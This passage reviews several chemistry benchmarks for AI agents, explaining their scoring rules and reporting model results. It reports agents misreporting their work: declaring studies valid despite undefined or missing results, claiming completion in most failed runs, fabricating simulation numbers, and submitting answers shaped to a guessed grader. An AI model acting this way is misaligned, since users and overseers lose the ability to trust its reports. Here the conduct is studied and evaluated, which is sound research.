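Wu, Niu and colleagues published ElectrolyteMD-Bench in September 2026. Its single task is to compare three electrolytes, the liquids that carry lithium ions in batteries. All three contain the salt LiFSI and the solvent dimethyl carbonate. The dilute electrolyte has ten solvent molecules for each unit of salt, and the concentrated one has two. The third is the concentrated electrolyte with one molecule of TTE, a diluent that binds only weakly to lithium, added for each unit of salt. TTE is supposed to thin the liquid without changing the lithium ions' immediate surroundings, and the agent has to find out whether it does.

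The benchmark fixes the force field, the number of molecules (about 50,000 atoms per system), the temperature and the pressure. The agent builds the simulation boxes and decides how to equilibrate them and when to stop, with up to 100 nanoseconds of simulated time for each system. It must then report densities, the neighbours of each lithium ion, the clustering of ions, diffusion, viscosity, conductivity and the transference number, which is the share of the current that lithium carries. It must also divide the trajectory into four equal blocks of time and analyse each separately, because large differences between blocks suggest that the run was too short.

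Submissions are scored with a rubric instead of being matched to stored values. Its 21 items fall into four groups: the simulation, the analysis, the evidence (whether the files, versions and reported numbers agree) and the outcome (whether the agent classified its remaining problems correctly and drew the right conclusion from them). A model judge rates each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and experts review the ratings and make the final decision. The team set the basic requirements before the tests but worked out the detailed criteria after seeing the agents' submissions. This let them account for mistakes they hadn't foreseen, but makes the scores harder to compare with those of a future agent that fails in a new way.

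All eight combinations of model and agent program earned full marks for the simulations, so all 24 runs (three per study) were valid. However, none of the eight studies met all the scientific requirements.

| Agent program and model | Analysis, of 7 | Evidence, of 5 | Main fault in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | Too little sampling for some results |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 3 | Numerical error in the block results |
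| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 5 | Required transference number missing |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 1 | Wrong formula for the transference number |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 3 | 2 | Required transference number missing |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 3 | Required analyses incomplete |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 3 | Required analyses incomplete |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | 0 | 2 | Required analyses incomplete |

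The overall score weights the four groups equally, so a valid set of simulations earns 25 points out of 100 before any analysis. By this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings give about 81 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenCode gets more than 50 with no credit for analysis. The pass or fail verdict is therefore easier to interpret than the score, but it is very strict. Without a human study under the same limits, it is hard to know how many researchers would have passed.

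#### A wrong formula that looks like noise

The wrong formula in the fourth row is a good example of a silent error in analysis. The transference number depends on three coefficients, which describe how the positive ions move relative to each other (*L*₊₊), how the negative ions do (*L*₋₋), and how the two kinds move together (*L*₊₋). For ions with single charges,

*t*₊ = (*L*₊₊ − *L*₊₋) / (*L*₊₊ − 2*L*₊₋ + *L*₋₋).

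With invented values of 3, 4 and 1 for the three coefficients, this gives (3 − 1) / (3 − 2 + 4) = 0.40. Some researchers multiply each coefficient by the charges of the two ions, which turns *L*₊₋ into −1 and requires plus signs in the formula instead of minus signs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode used the multiplied coefficients in the formula meant for the original ones. In the invented example, that gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 4) = 0.44, which looks as reasonable as 0.40.

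The agent then misdiagnosed its results, reporting that the transference numbers for two of the electrolytes needed more sampling and that the third had converged. It had computed the wrong quantity, so a longer simulation would only have made that value more precise.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error was easier to see. It stored volumes as 32-bit numbers and multiplied them by Boltzmann's constant in SI units. For a box of this size, the product is around 10⁻⁴⁷, which the 32-bit format rounds to zero. Dividing by it produced infinities and undefined values in the block results for all three electrolytes. The agent declared the study valid without fixing the calculation. MiniMax-M3 also declared its study valid, even though it had listed four sets of missing results.

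#### The same agent, three times

Wu, Niu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol two more times. The agent gave the same answer to the structural part of the question in all three runs. It found that lithium ions have similar surroundings in the concentrated and diluted electrolytes, with more of the salt's negative ions and less solvent than in the dilute electrolyte.

Its transport results were much less stable. One estimate of how fast lithium diffuses in the concentrated electrolyte was 11.6 times another. The production runs it kept lasted 5, 2 and 20 nanoseconds, and the reviewers judged that the higher estimate was based on too little sampling. Grading a single run against one stored number would have hidden this spread. The spread also shows why MDGym's fixed reference and 5% tolerance are hard to extend to slow, viscous liquids, where even a careful researcher may need a long simulation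 to get a reproducible value.

### What newer models have changed

Newer agents appear to be much better at getting a simulation to run. In the April and May tests, fewer than half of the GROMACS runs that Claude Code and Codex initialised reached production. By September, all eight combinations in ElectrolyteMD-Bench had produced valid runs of three large systems, also in GROMACS. However, the September agents also had far more freedom to correct mistakes and were given parameters for every molecule, so the difference can't be attributed to newer models alone.

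Scripts that models write without help still fail fairly often. *ChatAtom* (2026) presents a system of cooperating agents for LAMMPS and tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models worked alone, 92 of their 144 scripts ran to completion. Within the system, where a second agent reviews each script before it runs, as many as 132 of 144 did. These counts would include simulations that finish with wrong results, such as the water simulation in the fixed box.

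There is less evidence that agents notice such mistakes unprompted. NVIDIA tested coding agents in August 2026 on 45 simulation pipelines, including MD simulations of lithium diffusion, and found that the agents never questioned whether the requested property made physical sense. The company recommends explicitly asking agents to check this, estimate uncertainty, and reproduce a known result. An agent that first had to reproduce the density of liquid water under the stated conditions would have a good chance of discovering that its simulation box could not change size.

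No results appear to be available for the newest models on MDGym, the full MDArena or ElectrolyteMD-Bench. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) tests models including GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4 on 94 tasks in computational materials science, but its developers ran the computationally intensive simulations in advance. Its results therefore can't show whether these models would equilibrate a liquid properly or stop a run too soon.

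## Crucible Bench: from molecular design to chemical analysis, graded by fixed rules

Besides running simulations, a chemist working on a new compound has to design the molecule, plan a way to make it, find good reaction conditions and identify the product from its spectra. Crucible Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, has tasks for all four steps. Code grades every submission by fixed rules, without a model judge.

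Its 1,078 tasks fall into 12 families, which follow the cycle that chemists call design, make, test and analyse.

| Stage | The agent submits | Full credit requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A molecule, or "null" if the request is impossible | Every constraint met | 163 |
| Make | Up to 10 synthesis routes | One identical to the patent's | 100 |
| Make | Up to 10 sets of reaction conditions | One with the patent's chemicals, within 10 °C | 150 |
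| Make | A predicted yield | Within 10 percentage points | 50 |
| Make | A structured version of a written procedure | All fields matched (partial credit) | 100 |
| Make | The best conditions found in a limited number of experiments | The highest yield available (partial credit) | 50 |
| Test | An energy | Within 1.0 kcal/mol | 70 |
| Test | A hydration energy or acidity constants (pKₐ) | Within 1.0 kcal/mol or 1.0 pKₐ unit | 70 |
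| Test | A reaction barrier | Within 2.0 kcal/mol | 35 |
| Test | Files from a molecular dynamics workflow | MDArena's checks passed (partial credit) | 20 |
| Analyse | Up to 3 structures that fit the spectra | The first has the right atoms bonded together | 150 |
| Analyse | Crystal phases, chromatography times or reaction rates | The exact phases, or a value within tolerance | 120 |

"Test" here means simulation rather than measurement. The stages are also separate. The molecules for route planning come from patents rather than from the agent's own designs, so the agent gets no feedback when it designs a molecule that nobody can make.

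Agents use seven MCP servers with 75 chemistry tools, including PySCF, xTB, GROMACS and the synthesis planner AiZynthFinder. Each server also has five general tools for running Python, handling files and looking up chemical names. An agent gets 10 to 100 tool calls per task and has no internet access.

### From 1.8 million records to 1,078 tasks

The tasks come from 18 published datasets with about 1.8 million records. About 97% of the records, but only 250 of the tasks, come from the Open Reaction Database. A program extracted many of that database's reactions from patents and made mistakes, such as listing palladium, a catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues removed incomplete records, 52,940 reactions with conflicting conditions, and 24,536 reactions in which the question already contained part of the answer. They then sampled each family across a range of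 difficulty, using measures such as molecule size and route length.

Crucible Bench includes a task that has many possible answers, or whose solution depends on the test machine, only if there is proof that it can be passed. A design task needed a known molecule that met the constraints. A molecular dynamics task needed a stored solution that earned full marks in Crucible's environment, and only 33 of MDArena's 50 tasks had one. The other 17 may be good tasks whose solutions need different software or hardware. After the team set some of the 33 aside for development and cut those that needed the most computation, 20 remained. The computation cut removed 154 tasks across the design and simulation families, so the remaining tasks are probably less computationally demanding than the original set.

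### Numbers within a tolerance

The energy tasks use the conventional tolerance of 1 kcal/mol, except that the tolerance for barriers is 2 kcal/mol because they are harder to compute. Each of these tasks limits computing time to 5, 10 or 30 minutes, so the agent has to choose a method that can finish within the limit.

GLM-5.3 handled this well in one published case. It had 600 seconds to find the energy difference between two forms of a small molecule. The best method available, CCSD(T), is very accurate but slow. The agent ran a faster method first, then timed a single small CCSD(T) calculation at 58 seconds before committing to more. Its ten calculations took 573 seconds, and it submitted −4.8 kcal/mol, close enough to the reference of −5.44. MiMo-V2.6-Flash had 300 seconds for a similar problem and began with two large CCSD(T) calculations, which it estimated would take 30 to 90 seconds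 each. Time ran out before the first had finished. With no computed energy, the agent submitted a guess of +7.0, and the reference was −4.8.

Other agents got wrong numbers from calculations that finished normally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro computed the barrier for hydroxide reacting with fluoromethane, using a description of the electrons that suits neutral molecules better than negative ions. It submitted −12.7 kcal/mol, which is 10 kcal/mol below the reference. The agent realised what was wrong only after it had used up the rest of its computing time.

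Values outside the tolerance account for about 78% of failures in the simulation stage. For most models, more than half of these values were within twice the tolerance. A value that is off by 1.5 kcal/mol could still be accurate enough to rank two compounds whose energies are far apart, but the benchmark scores it the same as MiMo's guess.

### Matching a patent

A synthesis route earns credit only if it is identical to the one in the patent. For one target, AiZynthFinder found 501 routes to purchasable compounds, and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted ten. The first three differed only in the reagent that supplies one carbon atom to close a ring, and the third matched the patent. All ten passed the grader's validity check, but the agent would have scored zero without the third.

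The reference looks doubtful in this case. Liu and colleagues call the patent's reagent ethyl carbonate, but the stored text, CCOC(O)O, describes a compound with two hydroxyl groups on one carbon, which is normally too unstable to isolate. The stored text is probably an extraction error. The agent's list of alternatives included triethyl orthoformate and formic acid, both ordinary reagents for this step.

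Other collections of routes have similar problems. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, found a reference route in an older benchmark with an implausible step that combines seven reactants. One planner had reproduced it exactly. *Retro-BLEU* (2023) describes a generated route that an exact-match test would reject, even though it is shorter than the patent's route and starts from simpler compounds.

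Morgunov and Batista relax the rule by also accepting a shortened version of the patent route if it starts from an intermediate that can be bought, but they still give no credit for a new route. In *SureRoute* (2026), an expert chemist inspected the proposed routes, which is fairer but too slow for a benchmark that anyone can rerun. *Project Ariadne* (2026) also uses matching, because the field has no established automatic check of whether a route's chemistry is sound. Crucible's rule is therefore normal practice, but a low score doesn't show how many of the routes would fail in a laboratory.

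Even the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored only 0.310, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning scored 0.030. Nemotron, Ling-3.0-Flash and Hy3 often submitted unusable routes, so strict matching can't fully explain their low scores. In Morgunov and Batista's tests, AiZynthFinder with its default search and no language model matched 36% to 41% of targets within its first ten routes. Those tests used other samples of patent routes and the relaxed rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But nothing in them suggests that agents improve on the planner they call, and running AiZynthFinder alone on Crucible's 100 targets would be an easy way to check.

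Some failures had nothing to do with chemistry. GLM-5.3 prepared ten valid routes for one target, but it retyped the file when submitting it and closed a bracket too early, so the grader couldn't read the answer.

Matching causes different trouble when the agent turns a written procedure into a structured protocol. In one case, the patent says to stir for an hour, filter off the solid, wash it with ether and dry it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash listed all four operations, but the reference has only filtering and washing. Precision is therefore 2/4 and recall 2/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The other three parts of the score were perfect, so the agent received

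(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.92.

It lost marks partly for including a drying step that is in the text. All 14 models scored between 0.629 and 0.715 on this family, a narrower range than on any other. Flawed references may be one reason better models gain so little. Agents can also try out their protocol on a simulated Opentrons robot, but the score depends only on the written fields.

### Molecules that satisfy constraints

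Design tasks accept any molecule that meets the requirements, however unusual. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₂₀N₂O₂ and three named groups, one of them "hetero N basic H". The task didn't define the names. The agent tested the group-detection software on familiar molecules and found that "hetero N basic H" meant roughly the opposite of what a chemist would expect. It then built a molecule that passed. This was a sensible use of tools, but the task was difficult mainly because of its vocabulary, not its chemistry.

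More than half of the design tasks (91 of 163) come from *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of drug-design problems, each built around a molecule already known to solve it. Many of the checks use Boltz-2, a machine-learning model that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein, and require a predicted binding probability above 0.7. The threshold is fixed, but the probability is a prediction, so a pass doesn't establish that the molecule would bind in a test tube.

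### Optimisation against random search

In the optimisation tasks, the agent looks for the conditions that give the highest yield. It picks a combination of ligand (a molecule that tunes the metal catalyst), base and other ingredients, and the environment returns the yield that chemists measured for that combination in a published screen. Each look-up uses up one experiment. The score is

(*y* − *ȳ*) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *ȳ*),

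where *y* is the best yield the agent found, *y*ₘₐₓ is the best in the whole screen, and *ȳ* is the best yield that the same number of random experiments would find on average. Results below 0 count as 0. If random search finds 70%, the maximum is 95% and the agent finds 85%, the score is (85 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.6.

GLM-5.3-Flash did about as well as chance when it had 20 experiments to search 264 possible conditions. It found the 11th best, with a yield of 49.2%, and scored 0 because random search averages 52.5%. That score can look harsh, but the best of 20 random picks from 264 has an average rank of 265/21, or about 12.6.

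The rule is too generous in another respect. Suppose random search finds 60% half the time and 80% the other half, an average of 70%. With a maximum of 95%, these outcomes score 0 and 0.4, because negative scores are set to 0. An agent that chose at random would therefore average 0.2 instead of 0. The 14 models averaged between 0.202 and 0.464, so some of their scores reflect luck that the rule doesn't subtract. The published table has no row for a random searcher.

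Ling-3.0-Flash scored highest here although it ranked twelfth overall. Its lead over the next model is only 0.023 on 50 tasks, which could be chance, but the four models with the best overall scores all did worse than several weak ones. A plausible reason is that knowing what chemists usually recommend may have put the stronger models at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found that on the Suzuki reactions, a common way of joining two carbon atoms, the three top models usually began with XPhos or SPhos, two sophisticated ligands. They rarely tried triphenylphosphine, an old and simple ligand that had the best average yield in most of these tasks.

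*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that random search is the wrong comparison, because chemists already have purpose-built methods. The main one is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions, including data from the two screens that Crucible uses. Leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal. Their setup differed from Crucible's, but the result is evidence that Crucible's low scores don't reflect a general weakness of language models at optimising reactions.

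### What the 14 models scored

Liu and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with three runs per task. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Overall, with tools | Overall, without tools | Energies | Routes | Yield prediction | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 | 0.629 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.212 | 0.586 | 0.310 | 0.220 | 0.379 |
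| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.527 | 0.220 | 0.471 | 0.280 | 0.160 | 0.379 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.450 | 0.181 | 0.814 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.380 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.464 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.306 | 0.153 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.357 | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.418 |

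The overall score is an average over all tasks, so families with more tasks have more weight. The 78 tasks on predicting chromatography times count for more than optimisation and molecular dynamics combined. If GLM-5.3 had found the best conditions in every optimisation task, its overall score would have risen by only 0.03. If the six domains (design, synthesis planning, procedures, optimisation, simulation and analysis) had equal weight, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would tie at 0.55.

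Tools more than doubled the score of nearly every model, and the best models gained the most. Part of the gain is automatic, because an agent without tools can't run experiments or produce simulation files and so scores zero on optimisation and molecular dynamics. But those two families account for less than 0.03 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.306, so most of the improvement is on tasks that a model could at least attempt from memory. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from chemistry software, because the team also switched off Python and the other general tools. A third test with Python alone would separate the effect of chemistry software from that of general tools.

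A bigger gap is that no one appears to have published results for closed models on Crucible Bench. In May 2026, Han and colleagues found that three closed models solved 38% to 40% of SMDD-Bench, while four open ones solved 19% to 30%. Many of Crucible's design tasks come from that set, so the best available agents could probably score above 0.545.

### Ignored evidence and impossible requests

Reasoning helped least in the yield-prediction family. The best model scored 0.26, the same as answering 83% every time. Choosing 83% requires knowing the answers in advance, but a constant answer is still a weak baseline. The models predicted yields that were far too high. When the measured yield was below 20%, only one of their 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points.

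In one case, GLM-5.3 dismissed as "speculative" the idea that an additive might poison the palladium catalyst, and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. Tools were little help with such questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made seven tool calls on a similar reaction, and none returned anything about its yield. A model trained on yields can do much better, at least at choosing conditions. *Multimodal Transformer-based Model for Buchwald-Hartwig and Suzuki-Miyaura Reaction Yield Prediction* (2022) reports on a model trained on Suzuki data. Its top choices for 15 pairs of reactants averaged an 82% yield, compared with 87% for the best conditions and 43% for random ones.

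Agents also submitted results that their own work didn't support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations for the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule, but the tool rejected four because they needed too much computation. The agent noted that the rest were "not enough", made up for the missing results by scaling a correction from the other shape, and submitted a value twice the reference. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from its spectra, a tool showed that the agent's preferred candidate had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first, ahead of one with the right formula.

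In one molecular dynamics task, GLM-5.3-Flash was measuring how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein when it noticed that the simulation box's boundary had split the protein in two. It corrected the problem and got movements of up to 0.23 nanometres. It then reasoned that the benchmark's reference script might not include the correction, so it submitted the uncorrected values of more than 2 nanometres. The reference did include the correction, and the agent scored zero.

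Some design requests have no solution, and the right answer is "null". Liu and colleagues report that agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at seven such tasks, sometimes after writing that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". (Their list of sources has nine of these tasks.) These failures have little effect on the overall score, since an agent that never answers "null" loses less than 1% of the available credit. All of these requests come from *MolDesignBench*, and Crucible includes none of that benchmark's solvable ones, so a model that recognised the style could answer "null" without doing any chemistry.

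The original benchmark, *MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026), doesn't have this problem. It contains 2,000 requests, a tenth of which are impossible, for example because a required group conflicts with the limits on a property. Many of the limits are only implied by a description of the project. With tools, GPT-5.4 recognised 48% of the impossible requests for a new molecule and 31% of those for a modified one, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 2% and 0%.

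Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the request. When Jeong and colleagues stated every limit as a number, the share of impossible requests that Qwen3-235B recognised rose from 41% to 90% for new molecules and from 10% to 63% for modified ones. However, the models that caught more impossible requests, including GPT-5.4, also rejected some that had a solution.

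## FrontierChallenge and Terminal-Bench-Science: whole workflows delivered as files

In most Crucible Bench tasks, the agent submits one thing, such as a molecule or an energy. When chemists hand work to a colleague, they usually include a script, processed data, figures and a report, which must all agree with each other. FrontierChallenge, published in 2026, grades bundles of this kind, and an agent fails the task if it misses any requirement. Terminal-Bench-Science, released in August 2026, takes its tasks from researchers' own work and grades the resulting files with fixed tests.

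### What a FrontierChallenge task contains

Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 300 workflows from scientific and engineering practice for *FrontierChallenge*. They work for Apodex, which also develops its own agents. They have released 97 of the workflows, drawn at random from those that don't need a graphics processor for grading, and keep the other 203 private. Four of the six domains, with 71 of the released workflows, are mainly chemistry or materials: quantum chemistry, materials characterisation, analytical chemistry, and electrochemistry and environment. The other two are molecular dynamics and life science.

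Each task consists of an objective, fixed input files, the software the agent may use, a list of files to deliver, and a grader. The agent sees the instructions and inputs but not the reference results or the rubric.

In one published example, the agent has to follow a Suzuki coupling by thin-layer chromatography. A chemist puts small spots of each sample on a line near the bottom of a coated plate and stands the plate in solvent. As the solvent climbs, it carries each compound a characteristic fraction of the way, called the compound's Rf:

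Rf = distance the compound travels / distance the solvent travels.

The agent gets a picture of the plate under ultraviolet light, where the compounds appear as dark spots. Three of the eight lanes are for comparison, and the other five contain samples taken from the reaction after 0, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The agent also gets the expected Rf range of each compound, factors that correct for how strongly each one darkens the plate, and a rule for deciding when the reaction is finished.

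The designers tilted the starting line and the line the solvent reached, so the agent has to measure both in each lane. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the last lane these lines are 14 and 74 mm above the edge of the plate and a spot is at 38 mm. Its Rf is (38 − 14) / (74 − 14) = 0.40. An agent that uses the first lane's lines, at 10 and 70 mm, gets (38 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 0.47. If the product's range is 0.35 to 0.45 and the starting material's is 0.46 to 0.56, this agent mistakes product for starting material and concludes that the reaction has barely begun.

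The correction factors can also change the conclusion. Suppose the product's spot measures 600 units after 60 minutes and the starting material's measures 100, but the product darkens the plate twice as strongly. The product's share is then 300/400, or 75%, but without the correction it would be calculated as 600/700, or 86%. If the rule is to stop the reaction at 80%, an agent that omits the correction stops it too early.

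The agent must deliver five tables, an annotated picture of the plate, a plot of the darkness along each lane, a report, and a script that reproduces the analysis. The tables cover plate quality, individual spots, the composition of each lane, reaction progress, and the endpoint. An agent that recommends the right endpoint but omits one of these tables fails.

### Full completion and partial credit

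Each task's grader checks the files, numbers, formats and figures, and whether the code runs and the files agree with each other. If a requirement in the rubric calls for judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol scores it three times and the grader takes the average. Total scores range from 0 to 100, and an agent passes a task if it scores at least 99.9. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed. The average score records partial progress.

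Su and colleagues tested 12 models in 13 configurations, with one run per task. Most of the models came out between June and August 2026. The table shows the seven configurations whose average scores the paper reports in its text.

| Model and scaffold | Average score | Pass rate (97 tasks) | Medium (23 tasks) | Hard (74 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 87.9 | 20.6% | 39.1% | 14.9% |
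| Grok 4.6, Claude Code | 86.6 | 20.6% | 43.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 85.5 | 17.5% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 84.9 | 17.5% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 84.7 | 15.5% | 39.1% | 8.1% |
| Apodex 1.1, Frontier Agent | 74.5 | 12.4% | 30.4% | 6.8% |
| Apodex 1.1, Claude Code | 71.8 | 10.3% | 30.4% | 4.1% |

The top two passed 20 tasks each, and Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 passed 17 each. With one run per task, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. The gap between the average score and the pass rate is much larger and appears in every configuration. No results for newer models seem to be available.

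The pass rate also depends heavily on the domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Highest average score | Most tasks passed by one configuration | Failed submissions in which the judge found a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 12 | 43% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 6 | Not stated |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 2 | 97% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 1 | 95% |
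| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 2 | Not stated |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0 | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages correspond to 11 passes in quantum chemistry, 6 in molecular dynamics and 3 on the other 61 tasks. Grok 4.6 passed 18 tasks in the same two domains and 2 elsewhere. An overall pass rate of 20.6% therefore combines moderate success at simulation with almost complete failure at analysing measurements.

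### Six tasks, an average of 94.9 and no passes

An average of 94.9 in electrochemistry means the agent lost about 5 points per task. An agent that missed one of 20 equally weighted requirements in every task would score about the same.

All 13 configurations failed all six tasks, a total of 78 runs, although at least three of them averaged above 90. Six failures by a single agent would be weak evidence, because an agent that passes 20.6% of tasks in general would fail six in a row about a quarter of the time. But when different models all get most of the work right and none gets everything right, the cause is probably something in the tasks. It might be one difficult scientific step, a requirement that the instructions don't make clear, or a judge that rarely gives full marks.

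The paper's analysis of failures doesn't show which. Su and colleagues recorded whether the model judge or the fixed checks had found a problem, but not which requirement the agent had missed. A problem found by the judge might be a misread measurement, an unlabelled axis or an inadequate explanation in the report. They also warn that differences between domains partly reflect how the graders were built.

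In quantum chemistry, agents delivered complete bundles for up to 12 of 20 tasks under the same strict rule, so they can keep track of a list of files. In life science, fixed checks found faults in half of the failed submissions and average scores were lower, which suggests that failures came from missing files or wrong results more than from a harsh judge. The three domains with almost no passes are also the ones where the judge found a shortfall in nearly every failed submission.

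The scoring rule makes the judge's consistency very important. Su and colleagues set the threshold at 99.9 instead of 100 to absorb small variations between the judge's three scores. But suppose a requirement is worth 3 points and the judge awards them twice and withholds them once. The average falls to 99.0, and the agent fails. This happens for any requirement worth more than 0.3 points, so in practice the judge has to give full marks every time. Suppose a perfect submission faces ten such requirements, and the judge correctly recognises each as met 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the submission passes with a probability of

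0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

The real error rate is unknown. Grading a few expert-written solutions would show whether a perfect submission can pass, but Su and colleagues report no such test. Without it, the near-zero pass rates in these three domains are poor evidence that agents can't do the science. A rerun with newer models would also help, because if much stronger agents still passed none of the electrochemistry tasks, flaws in the tasks or the judge would become the more likely explanation.

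### For and against all-or-nothing scoring

All-or-nothing scoring suits work whose parts depend on each other. With partial credit, an agent that forgets the correction factors in the chromatography example could still earn most of the points for its script, its pictures and a well-organised report, although its recommendation is wrong. A chemist who receives a bundle that is 95% correct doesn't know which 5% is wrong and may have to redo much of the analysis to find it, but a partial-credit score doesn't reflect that extra work.

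However, the rule treats a missing axis label the same as a wrong endpoint. It also makes the pass rate depend on how finely the designers divided the requirements. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 77% of tasks with 5 requirements, 36% of those with 20 and 21% of those with 30. A low pass rate in one domain may therefore mean only that its tasks have more requirements.

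If every requirement matters, the pass rate is the better guide to whether someone can use the result unchecked. A fairer rule would fail an agent for errors that change the conclusion and deduct points for other errors. The designers would have to decide in advance which errors change the conclusion, and researchers would sometimes disagree.

### Claims of completion after failure

Users don't have the grader, so the agent's own account of its work matters. Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs for words that claim completion. They found them in 75.5% of the failed runs (641 of 849) and 90.1% of the successful ones. About 109 of the 750 runs that claimed completion had passed, or 14.5%, compared with 12.5% of all runs, so the claim gave a user almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

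The strict threshold makes the 75.5% look worse than it is. An agent that delivered every file but lost one point for a figure can reasonably say it is finished, since it can't see the rubric. A keyword search may also count messages that report completion and then list problems. These explanations are weaker for the runs that scored below 50, 61.2% of which still used such language. An agent that claims completion may have done real but incomplete work, which is a different failure from reporting numbers for simulations that never ran, as Qwen3-Coder did in MDGym.

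Agents rarely stopped because they had run out of time. Only 13 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that work was still in progress. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs took less than about 8 minutes, but seven lasted over an hour, so the agent usually had time to check its files for longer.

Errors during a run are also a poor warning sign of failure. At least one tool call failed in 94.2% of the successful Claude Code runs and in 80.7% of the unsuccessful ones. A successful agent often gets an error message, fixes the problem and carries on.

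### Model judges that score the trajectory

Su and colleagues also had model judges score how the agents worked, separately from the files they delivered. The judges read 1,164 trajectories without seeing the reference results. Each task had 13 shared criteria and 6 to 10 of its own, grouped under six headings:

- **Coherence:** whether the agent keeps its files and plans consistent over a long run.
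- **Evidence:** whether its statements match what its tools returned.
- **Alternatives:** whether it considers other explanations and methods.
- **Scope:** whether it checks the limits of its results and reasons about failures.
- **Tools:** how well it runs its software.
- **Repair:** whether it corrects itself after a check.

Every configuration scored lowest on scope. This is consistent with the many unjustified claims of completion, since an agent that looked for the limits of its work would presumably notice more of what was missing.

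Across the 12 configurations, the trajectory scores correlated strongly with the average score (0.87) and the pass rate (0.83). Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark measures the ability to carry out long tasks. A simpler explanation is that better models tend to do better on any test. The scores also include a penalty unrelated to the quality of an average run, because the team multiplied each configuration's average by the square root of the share of its runs that passed an integrity check. For Qwen3.5-397B, only 69 of 97 runs passed, which lowered its score from about 3.13 to 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 4.

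The judges for both kinds of score were also contestants, which is a problem because a model may prefer work that resembles its own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the delivered files and had the highest average score. GPT-5.6 Terra, which came fourth, was the main judge of the trajectories, and Claude Opus 5, which came first, settled disagreements. The tables can't show whether the judges favored such work, but regrading a sample with a judge from another company would.

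Apodex both developed FrontierChallenge and entered its own model, but this appears to have mattered less, since the model scored well below the leaders. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a training process that turns errors on benchmarks into new practice tasks, but does not name the benchmarks in that passage. If FrontierChallenge was one of them, Apodex's model had an advantage over the others and still passed only 10 to 12 tasks.

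### Terminal-Bench-Science: workflows contributed by researchers

Terminal-Bench-Science extends Terminal-Bench to scientific research. Researchers at Stanford University lead it, and anyone can propose a task from their own work. According to the call for contributions in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench Science*, tasks proposed for the first version had to be checkable by deterministic tests, which ruled out literature reviews and hypothesis generation. This requirement avoids much of the doubt about FrontierChallenge's judge, but it excludes research that such tests can't grade.

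Contributors proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers approved 464 of the proposals. Contributors then submitted 386 finished tasks, of which 70 entered version 0.1. Specialists in the field checked whether each task was scientifically valid and realistic, other reviewers inspected its construction and tests, and a final reviewer checked its overall quality.

The reviewers also ran agents on the tasks, as Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page describes. Running the stored solution shows that a task can be passed, evidence that FrontierChallenge lacks. A second run uses an agent that tries to cheat, to check whether it can pass without doing the work. A third uses the strongest available models to check whether the task is hard enough. During the actual tests, the grader runs in a separate environment from the agent.

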